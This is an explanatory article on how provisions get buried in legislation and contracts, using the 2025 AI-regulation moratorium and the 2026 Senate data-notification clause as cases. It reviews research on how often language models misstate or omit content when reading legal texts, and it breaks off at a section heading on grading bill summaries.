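# Can language models find the provisions that bills and contracts hide?

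## How do provisions get hidden, and who notices them?

A buried provision is a clause in a bill, statute or contract that matters to the reader but is easy to miss because of where it sits, how it is worded or how late it was added. The problem is old. Legislators vote on bills too long to read in the hours they have, and most people agree to contracts without opening them. Language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, can now summarize a long document, search it and answer questions about it at low cost. How much that helps depends on why people miss such provisions. A clause in the 2025 United States budget bill is a useful case because many people did find it.

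The 1,037-page bill carried most of President Trump's tax and spending plans. Pages 278 and 279 held a ten-year ban on state regulation of artificial intelligence. In an early public text, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), the ban is subsection (c) of a section about modernizing government computer systems. Subsection (a) gives the Commerce Department $500 million for the work, and subsection (b) sets out how the department may spend it. Subsection (c) bars state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", with exceptions that include laws that make AI easier to deploy.

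That text is dated 11 May. Government Executive's *Reconciliation text includes $500 million for modernization and AI at Commerce* (2025) described the ban before the committee met to vote on the text on 13 May. On 16 May the Associated Press reported on it for a general audience. Its article, *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), said that dozens of state attorneys general had written to Congress against the ban. House Democrats objected to it repeatedly in debate before the House passed the bill on 22 May. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she "did not know about this section on pages 278-279" and would have voted no, the Washington Examiner reported. The bill had passed by a single vote, so hers could have defeated it.

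Reporters found the clause within days, but getting it noticed was a separate problem. A better search tool would not have helped the Associated Press. In Greene's office, it might have changed the result, but only if she or her staff had asked it the right question and paid attention to the answer.

Greene blamed the bill's size and the late changes to it, and her complaint had some merit. The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) reports that the final version reached the floor at 10:40 p.m., leaving members eight hours overnight to read it. The ban's wording had also changed since the committee stage, but the ban itself had been public for eleven days. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, had even longer to find the clause he came to regret, which would have limited judges' power to punish people who disobey court orders. The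 clause had left committee three weeks before the vote, and Deadline Detroit's *Michigan GOP Congress Members Voted for Big Beautiful Bill* describes a letter of 20 May in which 21 members of Congress protested to the Speaker about it. Flood told a town hall that the clause was "unknown to me when I voted for the bill."

The AI ban eventually drew enough notice that the Senate struck it by 99 votes to 1, The Markup reported. Six months after the House vote, people noticed another clause before the final vote on it, but it still became law.

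### The senators' phone records

In November 2025, after much of the federal government had been shut for 40 days, Senate leaders agreed on a funding bill to reopen it. One part of that bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025), pays for Congress itself. Its last section, 213, is headed "Requiring Senate notification for disclosure of Senate data" and fills the last 13 of the act's 64 pages. The section's first pages require phone and internet companies to tell a senator's office when investigators ask for the senator's data, and they let a court delay that notice only if the senator is a formal target of a criminal investigation.

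Page 60 let senators sue the United States if investigators obtained their data without notice. A senator could seek $500,000 or the actual damage, whichever was greater, for each violation, with each device, account or record counted separately. Page 63 applied these rules to searches as far back as 1 January 2022. That date mattered because the FBI had analyzed phone records of as many as ten senators in 2023, during the special counsel Jack Smith's investigation of the attempt to overturn the 2020 election.

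*House votes to repeal new law that allows senators to sue government* (Freking and Jalonick, 2025) reports that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, put the clause into the bill in the final hours before the Senate passed it. House members learned of it around the following Monday, two days before their own vote. Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, testified for the bill and admitted that he had not known about the clause. Roll Call's *Senate payouts unnerve some in House GOP ahead of shutdown vote* quotes Representative Austin Scott of Georgia calculating that one senator with several phones and email addresses might claim for six violations, which would total $3 million.

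The House passed the bill anyway. Any amendment would have sent it back to the Senate and prolonged the shutdown, and the Republicans on the Rules Committee rejected a proposal to remove the clause. A week later the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal the clause, while Senate Republicans defended it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Republicans Clash Over Law That Could Net Senators Millions* (2025).

Thune would not bring the repeal to a vote, so in January 2026 the House used the Senate's own tactic and attached the repeal to a package of spending bills. The Senate had to pass the package by 30 January to avoid another partial government shutdown, according to NOTUS's *House Jams Senate With Measure Stripping Senators' Abilities to Sue*. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Lindsey Graham, who had said he would sue, held up the package until he was promised a later vote on a legal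 remedy for people wronged by the investigation. The repeal became law on 3 February 2026, according to *Heinrich's Repeal of the 'Arctic Frost' Provision Signed into Law* (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, 2026).

Everyone involved had a reader who could find the clause. The House needed two more weeks, or a way to remove one section without reopening the whole bargain. If a model had flagged Section 213 on the Sunday, members would have had one more day to argue about it.

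### Eight ways to hide a provision

The two bills between them contain examples of nearly every common method.

- Length is the simplest. The AI section had about 450 words, by the count of Tuquero (2025) for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, in a bill of more than a thousand pages.
- Late insertion leaves a clause in plain view and takes away the time to reach it. Section 213 arrived in the last hours of a negotiation that had lasted for weeks.
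- An unrelated host bill carries a clause past people who are watching for something else. The Politics Chicks, Branham and colleagues (2026), in *The BAAJA Hides a Massive Permitting Overhaul Inside a Survivors Bill*, object that senators did this in November 2026 with new rules for approving large building projects. They were campaigning against the bill, so their description of it is a partisan one. By 2 December it was awaiting the president's signature, and Raw Story's *Fine print in bill headed to Trump's desk ties hands of future presidents* (2026) reported that legal experts were still raising alarms about its details.
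- An altered definition changes the meaning of every clause that uses the term. On page 54, Section 213 extends an existing definition to a senator acting "in a personal capacity" or through an election campaign. Personal and campaign accounts thereby come under the law, once the office has given notice of them, though the clause about payment mentions neither. Researchers now use altered definitions to test language models.
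- A cross-reference sends the reader elsewhere for the part that matters. Section 208 of the same act bans certain equipment from any "foreign adversary", a term that takes its meaning from "covered nation" in section 4872(f) of title 10 of the United States Code. The bill does not list the countries.
- Some clauses consist of editing instructions for a law that the reader cannot see. Section 211 inserts the characters ", 218d" after "212(c)" in a statute of 1995. Only the heading reveals that congressional staff thereby gain workplace protections for nursing mothers.
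- Silent deletion goes a step further, since the words at stake appear nowhere. Section 113 strikes subparagraph (C) from two paragraphs of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 without printing either. From what remains, a reader can tell that the House of Representatives drops out of some rule about acquisitions, and no more.
- Bland wording discourages the reader from going on. "Notification" stood over the $500,000 payments, and "modernization initiative" over the ban on state AI laws.

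Section 213 combined these methods. It was added late to a bill to reopen the government, had a dull heading, changed a definition, and amended a 2005 statute that few members would have had open beside them.

### Why intent is a poor test

Intent is a poor test of whether a provision is hidden, because the evidence of intent is nearly always ambiguous. This is true even of Section 213, which infuriated almost everyone in the House. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Repeal of Senate Notification Requirements Relating to Legal Process* (2025), Austin Scott told the House that the language had gone through no committee and could never have become law after open discussion. Thune publicly defended the clause as an answer to a breach of the separation of powers. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said he had agreed to it so that Democrats would have the same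 protection against the Trump administration. Senator Rick Scott of Florida, whom the clause would have let sue, said, "I have no idea how it got in". A plan to slip something past the House would have left much the same evidence as an ordinary, hurried bargain between leaders.

The AI ban is even harder to call a secret. Before the committee published its text, Senator Ted Cruz suggested at a public hearing that there be a ten-year "learning period" without state regulation. After Greene complained, he told NOTUS that the ban was "a terrific policy" and that he had vocally advocated it.

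The form of a clause also doesn't show whether its author meant to hide it. Congress routinely changes old laws through instructions to edit their text, because this method is exact. Section 211 is about as opaque as a provision can be, but the committee's majority advertised it in a summary of the bill. Even the repeal of Section 213 was one sentence that identified the section by number, title and division, and described its contents only by its heading.

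For these reasons, the definition at the start is based on effect. A provision counts as buried if it matters to the reader and the reader is unlikely to notice it, whether or not anyone can prove a motive. The drawback is that burial then depends on the reader. The AI ban was buried for Greene but plainly visible to Brendan Boyle, the Pennsylvania Democrat who brought it up during the debate. So nobody can draw up a single list of the buried provisions in a bill. A state attorney general, a phone company and a new mother on the Capitol staff would each want a different list, and a model that isn't told who is asking has to guess which one to give.

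### How rarely people read contracts

Congress has an opposition with a motive to read the bill, but people who click "I agree" mostly have nobody to read the terms for them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The biggest lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern, in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. They could read the privacy policy or skip it with a "quick join" button, and 74% skipped it. Everyone then saw the terms of service.

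Newser's *Study Finds We Might Owe Microsoft Our Children* reports that the average participant spent 51 seconds on those terms, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read at normal speed. The few who opened the privacy policy spent 73 seconds on it, though reading it would have taken half an hour. Of the participants, 97% accepted the privacy policy and 93% accepted the terms. Those who declined the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted.

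Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch wrote traps into the terms. One provided for sharing users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers. Another had users "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network as payment. Ninety-eight percent of participants missed the traps. Students signing up for an unfamiliar site have little at stake, which may exaggerate the effect somewhat, but the margin is so wide that the finding would hold even if the exaggeration were large.

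Real shoppers do no better. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies to test the informed-minority hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, sellers in a competitive market will keep their terms fair as long as a few buyers read them and take their business elsewhere, because sellers cannot tell which buyers read the terms. Lawyers and economists often use the idea to argue against regulating standard contracts. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it, so there were probably too few readers to keep the terms fair.

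Readers can also overlook an offer of money in the same place. In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Ayres and Schwartz recount how the company PC Pitstop included a clause in its licence saying that people who read it and got in touch might be paid. Four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

Terms that people don't read can still harm them. *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2019) reports four studies of how laypeople react to contracts that a seller obtained by fraud. Clauses that people had ignored when signing still had a marked psychological effect on them when they later discovered the deception.

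Opening a licence takes one click, so Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle, rather than access, is reading and understanding the terms. A language model makes both easier. If even one shopper in fifty had a model read the licence, the informed minority might exist after all. That depends on the model reading well and on the shopper asking it to, and the budget bill gives some reason to doubt that shoppers would ask.

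### What it means for a model to read well

A model works from the text it is given and what it absorbed in training. Its context window is the most text it can take in at one time. If a bill is longer than the window, somebody has to cut it into pieces, which may separate the definition on page 54 from the $500,000 on page 60. A larger window solves that problem, but it doesn't by itself supply the 2005 statute that Section 213 amends. Cross-references, editing instructions and silent deletions all leave the decisive words outside the document, so the model also needs the laws that contain them.

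A model can misrepresent a text in several ways, and readers catch them by different means. A hallucination is a statement in the model's output that is false or that the source does not support, such as a claim that Section 213 let members of the House sue as well. Anyone who checks the claim against the page can catch it. An omission is the absence of something material, and a reader who has only the summary has nothing to check. People omit things too. The Senate Appropriations Committee majority's summary of the act lists bans on pornography and Chinese drones but not Section 213. Framing uses emphasis and wording to change how a text appears without stating anything false. For example, "The bill strengthens the Senate's right to know when investigators seek its data" would be a true sentence about Section 213, but it would leave out the fact that the section involved money.

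Evaluating a search also requires recall, the share of the relevant provisions in a text that the search finds, and precision, the share of the provisions it flags that are relevant. Suppose a bill has 400 sections, and ten of them matter to a particular reader. A model flags twelve sections, and six of those are among the ten. Its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and its precision is 6 out of 12, or 50%. Flagging more sections tends to raise recall but lower precision. A model that flagged all 400 sections would have 100% recall and 2.5% precision, and the reader would still have to search the whole bill.

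The reader in this example can work out the precision in an afternoon by checking the twelve flagged sections. To work out the recall, she would also need to know about the four sections that the model missed, which she was relying on the model to find.

How well a search does also depends on what the reader asks for. In a directed search, the reader tells the model what kind of provision to look for, such as one that stops states from regulating AI. In an open search, the model must pick out the provisions that deserve notice without that guidance. Greene would have needed an open search unless she already suspected what was in the bill. The most demanding kind of directed search is the statutory survey, a list of every provision in a body of law that bears on a given question. Government lawyers have left provisions out of such lists.

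To measure any of this, testers need a text whose relevant provisions they already know. One way to get such a text is to insert a planted provision, a clause or flaw that the testers write themselves and ask a reader to find. The NameDrop clause about first-born children is an example. Because Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had written the planted provisions themselves, they could tell that 98% of their participants missed them.

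## How often do models misstate what a legal text says?

Most published rates of legal hallucination come from tests in which a model answers questions about the law from memory or from a database that it searches. These rates are a poor guide to how often a model will misstate a bill or contract that the user supplies, because a model may invent court cases yet read a document correctly, or the reverse.

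### Answers from memory or a database

Papers on legal AI still quote two early measurements. In 2024 Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models about federal court cases and reported hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial research tools, which search a collection of legal sources before they answer, from vendors including Casetext, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026). Vendors had marketed some of these tools as hallucination-free, but they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

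The strongest current models hardly ever invent a statute. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions and checked the sections they cited against the Thai statute book. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of its 6,157 citations, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. The highest rate was 53%, from a small Nvidia model.

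Models make more mistakes with court cases than with statutes. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, ran 92 drafting prompts through eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures include cases that do not exist and case names attached to the wrong reference, but not real cases cited for something they never held. The gap also appears in Japan, where Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had a law graduate check 189 exam answers by older models. The graduate found that 66.9% of the references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the references to laws.

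A model can give a bad answer even when all the law it cites is real. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions written by practising attorneys. An answer counted as correct only if it met every item on the attorneys' checklist and every source it cited held up. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 42.9%, but scored only 8.7% without search tools. The standard is strict, since an answer could fail for missing points as well as false ones. With partial credit the same model scored 85.4%, so a typical answer was mostly right. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met the whole checklist and failed only because a link was dead or did not lead to the authority claimed.

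### When the model has the text

Supplying the relevant law helps by varying amounts. In the Japanese test, adding the relevant statutes to the prompt cut false references from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus and from 30.8% to 22.8% for OpenAI's o3, but made almost no difference for GPT-4o. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, gave seven models the statutes that the reference solutions to 81 German exam cases rely on, and the models' essays improved by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. In the Thai test, the proprietary models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers when given the sections the court used.

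All three tasks require the model to apply law to facts, which a person who wants to know what a bill says does not need. A test in *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) comes closer to plain reading. Demir and Canbaz started with 85 decisions of New York's highest court and had a model write short claims that each decision supports. Some claims were then altered so that the decision contradicted them or did not address them. Seven models labeled each of the 3,396 claims as supported, refuted or not found, given the full decision and one claim at a time.

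The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time and accepted 3.5% of the claims that it should have rejected. The worst, Llama 3.3, accepted 19%. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage, since Demir and Canbaz also used it to build the test. All seven models erred in the same direction, accepting 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it did not address. In one example, a decision mentioned a conviction under a numbered section of New York's traffic law, and the claim described the offence as leaving the scene of an accident with injuries. The description is accurate, but it is not in the decision. Most of the models labeled the claim as supported, presumably because they had learned in training what the section covers.

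Filling gaps with what such laws normally say is more harmful in a bill than in that example, where a reader of the decision might even welcome the explanation. The drafter of a bill may have departed from the usual rule on purpose, and a model that assumes the usual rule will get those provisions wrong.

Small error rates also add up over a long answer. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined systems that look up passages of a legal text and pass them to a model. The best system paired a keyword search with GPT-5. On the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, 1.5% of its claims had no support, but its answers averaged 18 claims each, and 20.1% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim. If errors fell at random, that figure would be about 24%, so they cluster only slightly. The exact numbers deserve some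 caution because the paper also gives a stricter count, limited to claims that the evidence contradicts, and for the civil code it tested, this count is higher than the looser one. That should be impossible if both counts are measured on the same basis.

Questions with a false assumption built in were especially risky. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems described one anyway. In a separate set of questions written by a legal expert, the GPT-5 system made an unsupported claim in 30.8% of its answers to false-assumption questions about the GDPR. Someone who asks a model how a bill protects her pension, when it doesn't, is asking the same kind of question.

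### Real sources, wrong claims

Misstatements of real provisions are harder to catch than fabricated cases, which a database lookup exposes. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

Models often miss citations that point to the wrong page of the right case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested fourteen model configurations on genuine citations from court opinions and legal briefs that Verma had altered. When Verma swapped in a different case, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, even though they were given the text of the wrong page. They tended to accept a page because it dealt with the right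 topic. When told to check the cited page closely, they caught more errors but also rejected more good citations.

Three legal analysts agreed with 84% to 88% of Verma's labels on a small sample, so a few pages labeled wrong may have supported the claim. That would narrow the gap but not close it. In a bill, the equivalent mistake is attaching a correct section number to a rule from a neighboring subsection, and a hurried reader who checks only that the section exists will miss it.

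Models also often fail to report that nothing fits. Demir used a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the ruling that a cited case stands for. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, he replaced the right ruling with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the six ordinary language models, chose a wrong ruling in 38% of these questions, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 86%. All six ran on their lowest reasoning settings, and more reasoning might have helped. A system designed to return probabilities instead of text had a lower rate, 30%, but it also failed to choose a ruling in 26% of the questions that did have a right answer.

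In response to results like these, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) argue in *Position* that the field has been measuring the wrong thing and that evaluators should treat legal hallucination as a failure of warrant, meaning that the cited authority does not justify the claim. A claim has warrant only if its source exists, applies in the relevant jurisdiction, is current, carries the legal weight that the answer gives it, and supports the claim.

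The main example is a person who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A model says yes and accurately quotes a federal rule that sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The wrong answer would pass a citation check and a test of whether the cited sentence says "30 days".

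The argument is persuasive as a definition but offers little evidence about models, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all 18 answers in their pilot by hand to show that the labels work. Their method also needs a legally trained person to review the claims, which is presumably why most benchmarks use less expensive checks. For a reader with a single bill, though, most of the list is easy to satisfy, since the bill exists and its jurisdiction is obvious. The reader still has to check whether the text supports the claim and, when the bill changes older law, whether the model has the current version of that law.

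### One clause, misread

Suppose section 40 of an imaginary Care Homes Act reads:

> (a) The Director may suspend the licence of a care home that does not file its annual staffing report.
> (b) Subsection (a) does not apply to a care home with fewer than 20 beds.
> (c) This section takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to reports due on or after 1 July 2027.

A summary might read, "The Director may suspend any care home that fails to file its staffing report." This drops the exception in (b), so the owner of a 12-bed home will think her licence is at risk. The word "any" makes the sentence false. If the summary had used "care homes that fail to file" instead, the error would look more like an omission, and she would find it harder to prove the summary wrong.

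Another summary might say that the Director "shall" suspend a home that fails to file, when the clause lets the Director decide whether to. A legislator who wants automatic penalties might then vote for a bill that doesn't contain them.

A summary could confuse the two dates in subsection (c). If it says that homes can lose their licences over missing reports from 1 January, it has copied a date correctly but given the wrong rule for every report due in the following six months. A line like this can matter a lot, as in section 213 of the 2026 appropriations act, which reached back to searches made in 2022.

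A model may also add a requirement that is not in the text. "After written notice, the Director may suspend the licence" sounds right because many licensing laws require notice, but this clause does not mention it. In the test by Demir and Canbaz, models correctly judged 97% of the claims that altered a condition in the court's ruling, but only 81% of the claims that added a plausible detail. Court decisions differ from statutes, but if the same pattern holds, a second model checking these summaries would be more likely to catch the lost exception than the invented notice.

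### Why amending bills are harder

Suppose a later bill contains one line about this Act: in section 40(b), strike "does not apply" and insert "applies only". This would shift the penalty from large care homes to small ones, though the bill mentions neither beds nor licences. Sections 113 and 211 of the appropriations act work the same way.

To say what such a bill does, somebody has to get the current text of section 40, make the edits in order, and read the result. A model that has only the bill can repeat the instruction, which is accurate but useless, or fill in the existing text from memory, which may be outdated. If the legislature had raised the threshold from 20 beds to 40 the year before, the model could describe the new rule fluently but get the number wrong.

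Merging amendments into an existing law is hard enough that governments treat it as a separate job. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) explains that France's official journal publishes only the original law and later changes to it. Staff at a government office merge them by hand for the public website, and the merged version has no legal force. The French team translated each amending instruction into a small computer program and ran it on the old text. Because the task has one correct output, this seems a better fit than having a language model predict the merged text. A model could then read the result.

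A model can still quote the old version of a law when the new text is in its prompt. In a test for *BLT* (2023), researchers made small but important changes to sections of the United States Code, put the changed text in the prompt, and asked for a subsection back. Claude 2.1 returned the original wording 17 times in 1,000. The model is obsolete and the rate was low, but a lawyer who had pasted in the new law would have had no reason to suspect that she was reading the old one.

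Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested how using the wrong version of a law affects models' answers. They gave 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, the correct section in either the text in force when the court ruled or today's text. In one case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a social security payment. The law at the time gave siblings nothing, but a later amendment added them. A model given the current text concluded that the sister was entitled to the payment.

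Using the wrong version of a law lowered scores by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale when an amendment had changed the rule, but did not lower them when it had changed only the wording. For repealed sections, scores fell by 0.79 points. The models still cited nearly the same section numbers, so someone checking only the citations would have noticed almost no difference. None of the 53 legal benchmarks that the Thai team reviewed grades a model on which version of the law it used. This omission matters because 55% of the 1,031 acts that Thailand has passed since 2002 amend or repeal an earlier one.

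Having a second model check the answers is a weak safeguard here. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes systems in which one model checks another's answers using a record of which document replaced which. Such records have gaps, and the checking models in that study relied on them. If the record omitted a replacement, the checking models would accept an answer that quoted the old document exactly.

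### Summaries of supplied bills and contracts

A legislator would most like to know how often a model misstates something when summarizing a bill from its full text. The commonly cited rates of legal hallucination don't measure this, and the closest research measures something slightly different.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of texts, one of which was European Union legislation in 24 languages. The human summaries scored higher for factual accuracy, by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. When the checkers counted only what the source text supported, the human summaries fell below the models' average on science news but not on the other collections, including legislation. However, the margins combine results for law, news and science, and they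 measure differences in score rather than how often models make errors.

The test suite in *Thomson* (2026) uses 3,269 bills from Congress and 1,237 from California. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades each summary against a reference summary on five criteria, one of which is hallucination. This design is weak for buried provisions, because if the reference skips a clause, the grader has little to check a statement about that clause against. For contracts, Demir describes an older test called ContractNLI, in which a model must decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. It tests single claims, not summaries.

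Measuring how often models misstate legal texts is difficult partly because expert time is expensive. Drozdov and colleagues needed about four attorney-hours to build each of their questions. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a project that already uses models to flag ambiguous clauses in Greek laws and to compare the laws with what politicians promised. In June 2026 its researchers were still trying to find lawyers with the right expertise to check the models' readings.

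## What do model-written summaries of legal texts leave out?

A summary can be accurate and still leave out the clause the reader needed. This is likely with buried provisions, because a good summary keeps what is central to a text, and a buried provision looks peripheral.

If a 500-word summary of a 1,000-page bill gave each part space in proportion to its length, a two-page provision would get one word. The ban on state AI laws took up about the same share (0.2%) of the 2025 budget bill, and even a bare description of it ("bars states from regulating AI for ten years") takes eight words. A summary with one 15-word sentence for every two pages of a 1,000-page bill would run to 7,500 words, or about half an hour's reading.

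A competent summarizer allots space by importance rather than length, so a two-page clause may get a whole paragraph, as the AI ban did in the press. But the usual idea of importance makes buried provisions easy to leave out. Kornilova and Eidelman (2019), in *BillSum*, the first collection of bills built for testing automatic summarizers, reasoned that summaries describe a bill's general effects, such as awarding a grant, while small edits to existing statutes appear only in the bill itself. A good summary, they wrote, "should contain only the major actions". This is sensible advice for a summarizer, but a drafter could also use it to decide where to hide a provision. One of the paper's examples is a 19-word insertion in the section of the Endangered Species Act under which the government decides which species to protect. It requires the consent of the governor of each state where the species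 lives, which could give every such governor a veto.

Models also disagree with one another about what matters. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the seriousness of the same details from medical consultations. The models' agreement scored 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, working from a written grading guide, scored 0.66. Clinicians can write such a guide because they broadly agree on what harms a patient. For a bill, somebody would first have to decide whose interests the guide should serve.

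### Omissions in long court files

The most detailed measurements of omission in long legal texts come from summaries of lawsuits. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *GAVEL*, compared summaries by twelve models with summaries by legal experts at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, who spend one to four hours on each summary. They used 100 cases, 83 of them filed in 2025. A case file can hold dozens of documents, and the sample included 20 cases at each of five lengths, from about 32,000 to about 512,000 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, and 32,000 tokens are roughly 24,000 English words. If the pages around the AI ban are typical, the 2025 budget bill was around 300,000 tokens long, between the two longest groups.

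The scoring uses a checklist of 26 items that a summary should cover when they apply, such as the filing date, the parties, the remedy sought and the terms of any settlement. A grading model extracts these facts from the expert's summary and the tested model's summary, then compares the two lists. Recall is the share of the expert's facts that appear in the tested model's summary, and precision is the share of the tested model's facts that appear in the expert's.

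Ten of the twelve models had precision at least ten points above their recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best overall, had a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3, so it left out nearly half of the checklist facts the experts included. Dou and colleagues conclude that the models omit key information more than they invent it. Their scoring probably understates the difference, because a true fact in a model's summary lowers its precision as much as a false one if the expert left that fact out.

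All twelve models recalled less from longer files. The table gives the figures for five of them, along with the average length of their summaries and of the experts' summaries.

| | Context window (tokens) | Recall, 32,000-token files | Recall, 128,000 | Recall, 512,000 | Words written, 32,000 | Words written, 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 63.6 | 57.6 | 47.9 | 405 | 560 |
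| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 million | 64.6 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 543 | 536 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 57.5 | 51.6 | 39.8 | 584 | 767 |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.7 | 960 | 840 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200,000 | 62.1 | 54.8 | 41.9 | 537 | 567 |
| Experts | | | | | 470 | 1,339 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had one of the steepest falls among the proprietary models, from 62.1 to 41.9, while its precision rose from 59.8 to 69.1. Truncation explains only part of the fall. The model's context window holds 200,000 tokens, and the researchers made longer files fit by trimming the end of every document, so at the longest length it received less than half of the file. (A government tool that received only the first pages of contracts had the same problem.) But Claude Opus 4.1 had already lost seven points at 128,000 tokens, where everything fit, and the three models with million-token windows lost between 14 and 18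 points over the full range.

The length of the summaries probably explains some of the rest. The experts nearly tripled their word count for longer cases, but most of the models barely wrote more, even for a file sixteen times as long. A summary that barely grows has to leave out more of a longer case, and if it keeps only the most obvious facts, its precision will go up as its recall goes down. Still, GPT-5 wrote 840 words on the longest files and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 536, and they had the same recall, so asking for a longer summary may not help much by itself.

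The exact scores are uncertain. When Dou and colleagues compared the facts that automatic graders extracted with those that human annotators had marked, the best grader, GPT-5, scored 72, whereas the annotators scored 84 against one another. All twelve models also date from 2025, and several generations have followed. Dou and colleagues mention GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 only to say that they were too expensive to include in a later experiment. Newer models presumably recall more, but the tests that include them use different tasks and much shorter texts, so they don't show how much more.

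### Rare facts and awkward places

The averages hide large differences between kinds of fact. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 for the filing date but 0.12, 0.11 and 0 on its three worst settlement items. The top five models together scored below 0.2 on settlements, on related cases and on court-appointed monitors.

Many readers would want a settlement's terms first, because they are what the two sides agreed to. Only 8 of the 100 cases had any, so the scores for them are shaky. But the reasons Dou and colleagues suggest for the failure would also apply to a buried provision. The parties' names appear throughout a case file, while a settlement is mentioned only a few times, usually near the end, and a clause on page 278 of a bill appears only once.

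Experts also included facts that fit none of the 26 checklist items. These appeared in 78% of their summaries, at an average of 6.8 each. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 overlapped most with the experts here, scoring 17.3 and 16.7 out of 100, and no other model scored above 10.5. These extra facts are the closest the study comes to buried provisions, because experts thought them worth reporting although they were not on the checklist. Some are routine, such as the fact that a case is closed, and two experts would presumably choose different extras too. Even so, the models agreed with the experts far less on these facts than on the checklist.

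Dou and Xu add in *Gavel*, a web page about the project, that many models leave out the names of people and organizations. In a summary of a bill or contract, a name might show a reporter who benefits.

A passage's position in the text can also affect how a model uses it. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reviews older evidence, including a 2023 experiment in which models answered best when the relevant passage came at the beginning or end of a long input and worst when it was in the middle. Some models also give extra weight to whatever comes first when they summarize. When researchers ordered tweets by dialect, the summaries could favor whichever group came first, and a similar bias could affect which speakers a debate summary includes.

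Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seem to have much less of this trouble. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, an older model, lost more than 20 points when the key document was in the middle, and that extra reasoning generally reduces the bias. So a provision in the middle of a long bill is probably easier to find than it was in 2023, at least for a reader who asks a model a direct question. But the finding comes from question answering, where the question specifies what to look for, and a request for a summary doesn't. Section 213 was the last section of its own act, but other parts of the funding bill came before and after that act. A staffer who gave a model only the act might have received a different summary from one who gave it the whole bill, for that reason alone.

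### How researchers grade summaries of bills

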